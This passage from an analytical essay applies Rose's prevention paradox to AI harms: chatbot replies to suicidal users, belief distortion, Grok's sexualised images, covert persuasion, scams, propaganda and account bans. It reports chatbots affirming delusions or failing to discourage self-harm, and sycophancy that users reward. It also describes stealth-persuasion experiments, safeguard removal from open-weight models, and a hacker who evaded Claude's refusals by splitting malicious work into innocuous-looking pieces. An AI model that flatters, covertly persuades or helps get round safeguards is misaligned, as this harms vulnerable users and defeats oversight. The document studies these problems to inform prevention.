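| Manufacturers changed the recipe of an existing product | −12.0 |
| New products arrived and old ones disappeared | −2.5 |
| People chose different products or amounts | −1.6 |
| Total | −16.1 |

Three quarters of the fall came from changed recipes, which required no effort from the people eating the food. The effect was similar across income and education groups. (The campaign may deserve some of the credit for the recipes, since one of its aims was to increase demand for low-salt products.)

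Salt targets are a clear example of the prevention paradox in Rose's own sense. Bandy and colleagues modelled what would have happened if British manufacturers had met all their salt targets for 2024. Systolic blood pressure would have fallen by about 0.9 mm Hg in women and 1.3 in men, compared with about 5 for a patient starting a first blood pressure drug. Average life expectancy would have risen by about 6 days for women and 15 for men. Yet over 20 years there would have been about 103,000 fewer cases of ischaemic heart disease (uncertainty range 41,000 to 161,000).

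Tight control of a few companies is a population strategy when it changes what they sell to everyone, and a high-risk strategy when it changes only what happens on their premises, such as who can copy a model's parameters. Britain's salt targets give some reason for caution about the first kind of control. They were voluntary, manufacturers met only half of the 2017 targets for groceries, and by 2017–18 salt intake had risen again to 8.4 grams a day.

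Customers can also put the salt back. For solid food, Gressier and colleagues found that people's changing choices lowered sodium by 9.3 milligrams per 100 grams excluding table salt, but raised it by 3.2 milligrams when table salt was included. The diaries didn't ask about table salt directly, so this could partly be an artefact. People who add salt mostly harm themselves, unlike people who remove the safeguards from an AI model.

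### Where the two options come apart

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and the models' risks as spreading irreversibly once a developer has released the weights. Anderljung and Hazell likewise stress that nobody can undo such a release, even if severe harm follows. Built-in safeguards may still protect careless and vulnerable users, who have little reason to remove them, but they will do much less against deliberate misuse. Developers have to take most of their measures against such misuse before release. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends filtering the training data and testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to do harm.

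The next gap is smaller developers, whose products aren't covered by a rule that applies only to frontier developers. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Harm from careless use should be spread across models roughly in proportion to how much they are used, so a rule covering the most popular ones would deal with most of it. Deliberate harm won't follow that pattern if, as FAR.AI fears, people who intend harm seek out the model with the weakest safeguards. A company with 1% of all users could then have a large share of the criminals, provided its model is good enough for their purposes.

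Some of the strongest models are used only inside the companies that made them, where safeguards on public products have no effect. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, and Anthropic then gave it only to selected partners. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies were worried about releasing newer models. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from what outside users might do with it, but makes the developer's own conduct matter more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026)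 found that developers' legal obligations still take effect mainly when they release a model.

### Three cases

Suppose a teenager uses an AI tool to make a fake nude of a classmate. The harm is deliberate, but the teenager is an ordinary user with no special skill, and no school could reliably predict which pupils would do this. Screening users therefore wouldn't work. Models are the most useful population to look at, because only some image generators will make such pictures. The teenager's intention may also be brief, so a refusal could be enough to prevent the harm.

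Anderljung and Hazell use sexual deepfakes to illustrate the "Misuse Chain", which has three points for intervention. Developers can block sexual images and decline to publish the model's weights, social media companies can detect the pictures and stop them from spreading, and the authorities can punish the offender. A rule that covered only frontier developers would fail if the tool came from a small company. Bengio and colleagues write that such images are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are is still limited, so nobody can yet say how many of the people who make them resemble this teenager.

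A criminal group that automates extortion fits the first row of the table much better. It has few members, they have a settled intention, and the group may have hundreds of victims. Counting offenders would therefore make the problem look much smaller than counting victims would. A developer that notices the group can close the group's accounts, which is nearly what Rose meant by a high-risk strategy. Unlike Rose's patients, though, the group will try to come back under another name or move to an open-weight model. Controls on frontier developers would then help only to the extent that the group's second-choice model is worse at extortion.

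The third case is a developer's own employee who misuses an unreleased model. Everyone who might do this harm works for the developer or has been given access by it, so safeguards on a public chatbot would make no difference. Delaney and colleagues analyse the danger in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Employees may have the means because internal models can be stronger than public ones and some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access, and how they log and monitor use. They suggest keeping these reports confidential because the details could help a malicious insider.

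Recent incidents resemble this case but don't quite match it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders began using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, which helped the group get in. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. In October 2026, Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reported criminal charges against an OpenAI employee, whom the authorities also accused of using chatbots to plan the crime. These are allegations, and they concern spying on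 the company, not misuse of an unreleased model.

These incidents show that insiders can be a real security problem, but they are weak evidence about how often an insider would try to cause a catastrophe. Vetting and access controls also depend on the company wanting to stop the person, so they would do little against its chief executive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the related worry that internal models could concentrate power within the companies that build them, without outside oversight. Kwon and Casper contrast AI developers with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

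## Harm from ordinary users of general models

Rose's pattern should be easiest to find among ordinary users of general models, because there are very many of them and they can suffer harm or cause it unintentionally. Some also do deliberate harm that takes no skill, such as making fake nude pictures of people they know. Organised scams and cyberattacks take more skill and raise different questions. Researchers now have a lot of data on ordinary users, but most of it doesn't measure harm.

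### Troubled users of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It doesn't give the total number of weekly users, so the numbers in the last column are based on the 800 million that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported earlier that month.

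| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so the three numbers don't add up to a total. OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Because real cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimate considerably. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who weren't suicidal, those mistakes would come to 0.05% of users, a third of the published rate. The detector will also miss people who never tell a chatbot how they feel.

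Even if the percentages are exactly right, they measure how many ChatGPT users are troubled, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got help from the chatbot that they wouldn't have looked for elsewhere. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without a chatbot.

The 1.2 million people are the high-risk group, so the figure is not an example of Rose's pattern. The group is this large only because ChatGPT has so many users. The majority claim would be that most of the harm falls on the other 99.85%. By the formula for shares of cases, that is true unless the people who show signs of suicidal planning have more than about 666 times everyone else's risk. That ratio would be very high even for suicide, and is hardly believable for milder harms, such as following bad medical advice. But most cases nearly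 always fall outside a group this small. The weekly figure also understates the group's size, since different people will be in crisis at different times of the year.

### From troubled users to bad replies

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many conversations a year between Americans and chatbots about suicide or self-harm include a reply that encourages it or fails to discourage it.

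The estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Taking the 18% who live in the United States, then using OpenAI's share of web traffic to scale up for other chatbots, gives 34 million weekly American users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to each week's users gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. If chatbots replied badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% after that, as the estimate assumes, they gave 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

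The last step is the weakest. The percentages come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, and OpenAI says that error rates on them don't represent normal traffic. If chatbots replied badly in 10% of ordinary conversations in 2024 instead of 60%, the estimate for that year would fall to 400,000. A reply can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without encouraging suicide. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

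Mengesha and colleagues also searched a database of news reports maintained by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, they found three American cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm from 2025, with four people harmed. This search could find only injuries and deaths that reached the news, while the other method's figure of four million counts replies that should have been better. The number of people whom chatbots seriously harmed is presumably between the two figures, but that range is too wide to be much help.

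The trend may be more reliable than the totals. On these estimates, the share of conversations with a bad reply fell from 60% to about 33% while the number of conversations tripled, so the number of bad replies rose by about two thirds. The trend holds only if OpenAI's hard test conversations exaggerate the problem about equally for old and new models.

These figures seem to meet the conditions for a low-risk majority only in part. The cut-off is fairly defensible, because a company can recognise many of the people at high risk from what they type and offer them a crisis line. But the risk may be quite concentrated. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and that an average over all users could hide a much higher risk among them. Journalists may also be more likely to report a teenager's death. Severity ranges from a clumsy reply to a death.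 Independence is doubtful too. One user's crisis seldom sets off another's, but millions of people talk to the same model, so a bad update could raise the risk for all of them in the same week.

### Conversations that distort beliefs or replace judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a subtler kind of harm, in which a chatbot leaves people with false beliefs or does their thinking for them. This was largely an Anthropic project, and it covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It divided the problem into three kinds:

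- Reality distortion, where the chatbot supports a false belief, for example by agreeing that the government is watching the user.
- Value judgment distortion, where the user lets the chatbot decide what is right, such as whether a partner's behaviour is abusive.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a breakup message that the chatbot wrote.

A small Claude model discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, this is a loose measure of agreement.

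About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion. Severe forms of the other two were less common but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

"Potential" means only that the conversation could distort someone's beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs that it had, such as a user who ended a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. They think the true rates are probably higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to report a regret. But some of these users must have held the belief before they opened the chat.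 Users typically sought agreement and built on it when they got it. The study can't show what would have happened if they had taken the same idea to a friend or an online forum.

The risk seems to rise by degrees, as Rose's argument requires. Distortion was mostly more common at each higher level of vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, and dependence on it. But the risk may rise too steeply for the majority claim to hold. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. At those rates, a topic with the higher risk could produce as many cases as software from only 5% of all conversations.

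Whether moderate cases account for most of the harm also depends on how much worse the severe cases are. Sharma and colleagues had about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion to analyse. If these all came from the main sample, about 1,100 were severe and 6,100 moderate. Moderate cases would then account for most of the harm unless a severe case is more than five or six times as bad as a moderate one. Their example of a severe case is a chatbot that confirms a delusion about a government plot, while a moderate one might involve support for a questionable belief. A ratio of six is plausible, so moderate cases may or may not account for most of the harm here.

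More fundamentally, this study counted individual conversations, whereas Rose counted people. One person who talks to Claude about the same delusion every night would add seven cases in a week, so the results can't show whether a few users account for most of the distortion. They also come from a single company's chatbot, and other models may be better or worse.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to other conversations. This makes the prevention paradox, in Rose's sense, worse than usual, because a chatbot that stops agreeing with people may annoy the users it protects. Only some users rate conversations, so the result may not apply to everyone.

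### Fake intimate images

The clearest example of ordinary users making sexual images of others without consent involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on the social network X could publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

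Conger and colleagues, journalists at the *New York Times*, used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 images using a broader definition that included men and children. It estimated that 65% of the total, or just over 3 million images, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children. Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had consented. But Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95% of posts calling on Grok were replies to other posts, nearly always someone else's.

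The evidence that an AI product caused the harm is much better here than for mental health. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok over one day in early January. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to another version of the story, The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Some of Grok's users would otherwise have gone to those sites, but evidently most would not have.

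The episode also fits Rose's distinction between the causes of cases and the causes of incidence. Individual character may explain why one man digitally undressed a colleague in a photograph and another didn't, but it can't explain a fourteenfold increase in Grok's output within days over New Year, because the character of X's users can't have changed that much so quickly. They had a free tool that would make the images, a place to post them, and a famous example to copy.

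X could remove at least part of that cause. It limited Grok's image generation to paying users around 8 January and later said it had blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. The filters may not explain the whole fall, because paying users may differ from other users. Grok's own website and app kept producing sexual images.

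### Many accounts or a few

If a small number of accounts had made most of these images, X could have closed those accounts. Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images, sexual and otherwise, came from requests by 8,500 users, an average of a little over two each. The average would be the same if one account had requested 11,501 images and every other account had requested one. That case is implausible, but the average doesn't rule out less extreme concentration. The sample was also incomplete, which makes heavy users appear to have requested fewer images than they did.

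By contrast, *Grok’d*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, attributes "substantive proportions of the abuse" to prolific posters, but doesn't quantify those proportions. The centre collected 1,625 requests for abusive images during one hour on 7 January 2026. More than half used similar or repeated wording, which could mean that a few people pasted the same text or that many people copied one another.

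*Asking Grok* (2026) has better figures on how often people use Grok on X, although they mainly cover its use for questions and arguments. It found that 76.8% of users prompted Grok once and only 1.46% did so five times or more. Harassment accounted for 0.4% of prompts, so people who make sexual images could behave differently. Thousands of people probably made such images in January, and a minority probably made far more than their share, just as some drinkers drink far more than others. Nobody has shown whether that minority made most of the images.

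Few people made intimate images with AI before the tools were easy to use. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that only 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%) got a response on online forums for these images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found a much higher rate on the message board 4chan, 22.6% of 16,876 requests, and three quarters of the requests there were for pictures of people who weren't celebrities. The sites and methods differ, but in both studies far more people wanted images than could make them or get someone else to. Banning the few skilled members of such a forum might stop most of the supply. A free tool that makes images for anyone removes the need for skilled members, and the harm moves from a few makers to many ordinary users. How concentrated the harm is therefore depends on the product as well as the people.

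In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) report that Saveski and colleagues found in 2021 that most toxic posts on Twitter (now X) came from moderately toxic users. Hashemi and Macy found the same pattern on Chirper.ai, a social network whose 32,000 users are all AI agents. They grouped the agents by their number of toxic posts and added up each group's share of those posts.

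On Chirper.ai, 69% of the agents posted nothing toxic, and most of the toxic posts came from the middle of the remaining 31%. Canadian alcohol deaths follow a similar pattern. These findings support measures that reach more than the worst offenders, but they don't quite support the claim that most harm comes from the low-risk majority. What counts as "moderately" toxic also depends on where researchers draw the lines between groups, and a count of toxic posts gives an insult the same weight as a threat.

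Intimate images have the same problem with severity, since the totals for Grok combine pictures of adults in bikinis with sexualised images of children. They also fail the independence condition, because people copied one another's requests in public and anyone could pass the results on. Victim surveys avoid some of the difficulty of counting images. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. This suggests that the harm is fairly common, but the survey misses victims who never found out and can't show how many people made the images.

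### Covert persuasion

A chatbot could also do a very small amount of harm to nearly everyone who uses it by nudging their opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

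Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The smaller effect may be due to chance, which would typically make two groups differ by around 0.04 standard deviations if the groups were about equal in size. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that difference.

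Suppose the 1-point effect is real, and 100 million voters use the same chatbot and split evenly on some policy. If the chatbot argued against everyone's existing view, as in the experiment, about as many people would switch one way as the other, and the total would barely change. If it argued only for the policy, 1% of the 50 million opponents, or 500,000 people, would change sides, turning a 50–50 split into 50.5–49.5. A shift of that size would decide a very close referendum but wouldn't change the result of most others.

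A small shift in the average has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes, which is partly why Rose wanted to lower everyone's blood pressure. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone moves 0.034 standard deviations in the same direction, the share of people more than two standard deviations from the original average on that side rises from about 2.3% to 2.5%, or by roughly a twelfth. But the experiment doesn't show that everyone moves equally, and a few suggestible people could account for the whole average shift.

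Open persuasion is about 21 times as strong, so it would have the same total effect if one user in 21 had an openly persuasive conversation and the effects lasted equally long. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found across four experiments and 18,978 conversations that AI was better than champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds. But people have to be willing to sit through the argument. Survey experiments assign people to these conversations, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

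In theory, covert persuasion meets several of the conditions for a low-risk majority to account for most of the harm. Everyone has similar exposure, there is no obvious high-risk group, and each changed opinion counts about the same. But the cases aren't independent, because whoever controls the chatbot could push all its users in the same direction at once. A change of opinion also isn't necessarily a harm, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

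*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence so far of AI persuasion working outside studies. This is some reassurance about large effects, but a shift of half a point would be hard to see in an opinion poll. Comparing users of the same slanted chatbot with each other wouldn't reveal it either, since they would all have had the same exposure. Researchers would have to compare them with people who use a different chatbot or none.

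## Harm from a small number of capable actors

Organised fraud, hacking and covert propaganda fit Rose's argument less well than bad advice or fake pictures do. Few people attempt them, and one operation can reach thousands of victims. Most users never intend such harm, so nearly all of it must come from a minority. The size of that minority matters for prevention, as does whether AI is enabling more people to join it.

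Much of the evidence comes from AI developers, who investigate some of the accounts they ban and publish the cases they find most interesting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the cases the company considers most notable and novel, which it warns aren't typical misuse. Such cases can show how much one actor can do, but not how common such actors are.

### A few operations with many victims

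An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The apps claimed that everyone on them was human, and users paid to keep the conversations going. The studio also hired real people to take video calls to convince suspicious users that the apps were genuine. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money users lost, and some of the 25,000 may have lost only a few dollars.

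OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which switched between fake romances, investments, gambling sites and police fines. It may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI bases its estimates largely on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify the sums of money.

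Some of the people who typed those messages may have been victims. In the second network, users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI can't tell what happened to any particular worker, but criminal groups in the region are known to trap recruits in scam compounds. If a trafficked worker sends the messages, the criminal intent belongs mainly to the bosses, who may never open ChatGPT. If OpenAI closed the worker's account, the bosses could give the worker another.

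Hackers can reach far more people than scammers can, because one company may hold data on millions. Anthropic found several people using Claude whom it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. Members of the group also got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. These cases fail the independence condition, since the software company's affected customers all became victims through the same break-in.

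### How much fraud involves AI

Official statistics count victims' complaints, not offenders. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The table compares losses from some of the costliest types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
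| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $0.93 billion | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The AI-related share is probably an underestimate of how often criminals use AI. The FBI notes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The Cambodian networks used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and someone who gets a well-written message can't tell whether a person or AI wrote it. Victims are more likely to notice the use of AI in a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, which may be one reason the share is highest for investment fraud.

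But $893 million could easily overstate the harm that AI caused. The whole loss counts even if AI contributed very little to it, and we can't tell from complaints how much AI helped the criminals. Some complaints may also concern schemes that only claimed to use AI, such as a fictitious trading program. Romance and investment scams are much older than chatbots, and many of the victims would have lost their money anyway.

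Many victims never complain to anyone. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025 through a separate system. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency has estimated that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported losses for that year. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, multiplies the FBI's total by about seven. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the group's estimates as $148.2 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI. The second figure is also about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to assume that victims of AI-related fraud are as likely to complain as anyone else. The estimate also doesn't correct for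 victims who complained but never noticed the AI.

The best evidence of concentration in these statistics is cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of all losses reported to the FBI. The bureau attributes these scams largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. It doesn't say how many enterprises there are, and their workforce may be very large. Still, a third of the losses seem to come mostly from one kind of organisation in one part of the world, which gives investigators a target. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced charges against two people, the seizure of 503 scam websites, and a freeze on $700 million in cryptocurrency. This is a high-risk strategy, and investigators can pursue it without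 knowing whether the criminals used AI.

OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This ratio measures frequency of use, not money saved or lost. A scammer who writes one message and sends it to 10,000 people could cause more losses than many users prevent by each checking one suspicious text.

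### Propaganda and its audience

As with fraud, a few organisations produce a great deal of covert propaganda, but most of the operations that developers describe reached few people. Anthropic and OpenAI rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material confined to a single community on one platform) to six (the greatest impact).

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency that seemed to support whichever side was paying. The agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them through more than 250 fake accounts on X. Most of the articles got little visible response, and Anthropic put the operation in category two. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI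 checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. Typical posts about the institute got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated this operation at the lower end of category three.

Another Russian operation came close to a natural experiment. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and OpenAI later found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The first account had about 700 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, so follower numbers explain much of the gap but not all of it. Differences in wording may explain some of the rest. But all six tweets came from the same model and the same request, so access to AI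 can't explain why one did so much better.

Anthropic likewise found that propaganda reached the most real people when state media carried it. In the Central African Republic, one Russian-speaking user wrote material with Claude for a radio station that broadcast it daily, and this operation reached category four. AI made the scripts cheaper, but the operation depended on the station. An ordinary user with the same model and opinions would have had almost no audience. Exposure to propaganda is therefore likely to be heavily concentrated among a few accounts and broadcasters, although six tweets and a handful of investigations are not enough to estimate their share. View counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

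### What a count of bans measures

If a small minority of users causes the harm, the number of accounts developers ban might indicate the size of that minority. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 of the bans.

Most of those 1.45 million accounts may have harmed nobody. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, but also for breaching its terms of service or using Claude from a country where it isn't offered. The total isn't broken down by reason, so a student banned for getting homework help in an unsupported country counts the same as a banned member of a ransomware gang.

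Accounts also correspond poorly to people. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. A single account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One hacker worked for a month through legitimate customers' accounts, using stolen access keys.

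The harm behind a single ban varies even more. A count of bans gives the homework student the same weight as a consultant, probably based in Mali, who used one Claude subscription to help build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and at the consultant's request it could produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't shut down the system, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a different AI model.

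Bans can also rise because a developer gets better at catching people, or because the same people keep coming back and are banned again. After Anthropic closed the accounts of a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, the service's operator regained access within days.

The appeal figures don't measure how many bans were mistakes. Only 3.6% of banned users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 3.3% of the bans they appealed, or about 0.1% of all bans. Someone with a free account may find it easier to open another than to appeal. If innocent users rarely appeal, the number of mistaken bans could be far above 1,700.

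### Looking for 12,000 people among 1.2 billion

Even an excellent detector would have trouble picking out a very small minority of dangerous users. Suppose a developer has 1.2 billion users and one in 100,000 is dangerous, for a total of 12,000 people. Its detector catches 99% of dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and a real detector would probably be less accurate.

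| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous users | 11,880 | 120 | 12,000 |
| Other users | 1.2 million | 1,198.8 million | 1,200.0 million |

The detector finds nearly all the dangerous users but flags about 100 harmless people for each dangerous user it finds. If the developer banned everyone the detector flagged, about 99% of the bans would be mistakes. For at least half of the bans to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless user in 100,000.

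Rose's best high-risk group for heart attacks missed most of the cases, whereas the flagged group here includes 99% of the dangerous users, even though it is only 0.1% of all users. The developer still can't treat the people it flags as guilty.

A developer could instead use the detector to choose which accounts to review more closely. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1.2 million flagged accounts would take about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 110 people, which a large company could afford. A second check that was equally accurate and whose mistakes were independent of the first's would leave about 11,760 dangerous users and 1,200 others flagged. But two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, a crime novelist or a security researcher could look suspicious in both.

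Repeating the search would wrongly flag more people. If the developer ran the detector every week and it made its mistakes at random each time, it would flag about 5% of harmless users, or 60 million people, at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the total would be lower but some users would be under constant suspicion.

The proportion of dangerous users also matters a great deal. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, about 9% of the users flagged by the same detector would be dangerous. Catching 99% of dangerous users could prevent much less than 99% of the harm if the 120 people whom the detector misses are the most careful and capable. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less well when the same person divided the work into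 pieces that looked harmless.

### Hackers whom Anthropic banned

Developers could search for dangerous users more efficiently if they knew what those users had in common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for common features among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match each one's activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

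These 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned for hacking, and many other hackers presumably escaped notice. They amount to less than 0.1% of the number of accounts that the company banned for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone. The study's percentages therefore describe a selected group and should not be applied to hackers in general, let alone to Claude's users.

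Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the damage the person did or could have done. Risk analysts often multiply such components, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they wanted to notice someone who had built working malware even if there was no known victim. This is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it means a person who hasn't hurt anyone could get a high score. The researchers also say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores therefore can't be used as estimates of expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

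The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people asking Claude for help inside networks they had already broken into. For example, attempts to find user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while work on building tools such as malware fell by 12%. Those changes are fairly small beside a rise of 23 percentage points, but if many accounts had scores just below the medium-risk cut-off, a small general increase could have pushed a lot of them over it.

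Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. After removing skill from the risk score, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a person's skill and the rest of the score, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide, and it made no clear difference whether they used the chatbot or a coding tool. Only 54 of the 832 people used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, but they did have higher scores, with an average of 56 compared with 47 for the whole group.

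The account with the highest score belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, but the people behind this one had built a system that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. Guru and colleagues conclude that the ability to organise AI agents, rather than technical skill, now separates the most dangerous hackers from the rest.

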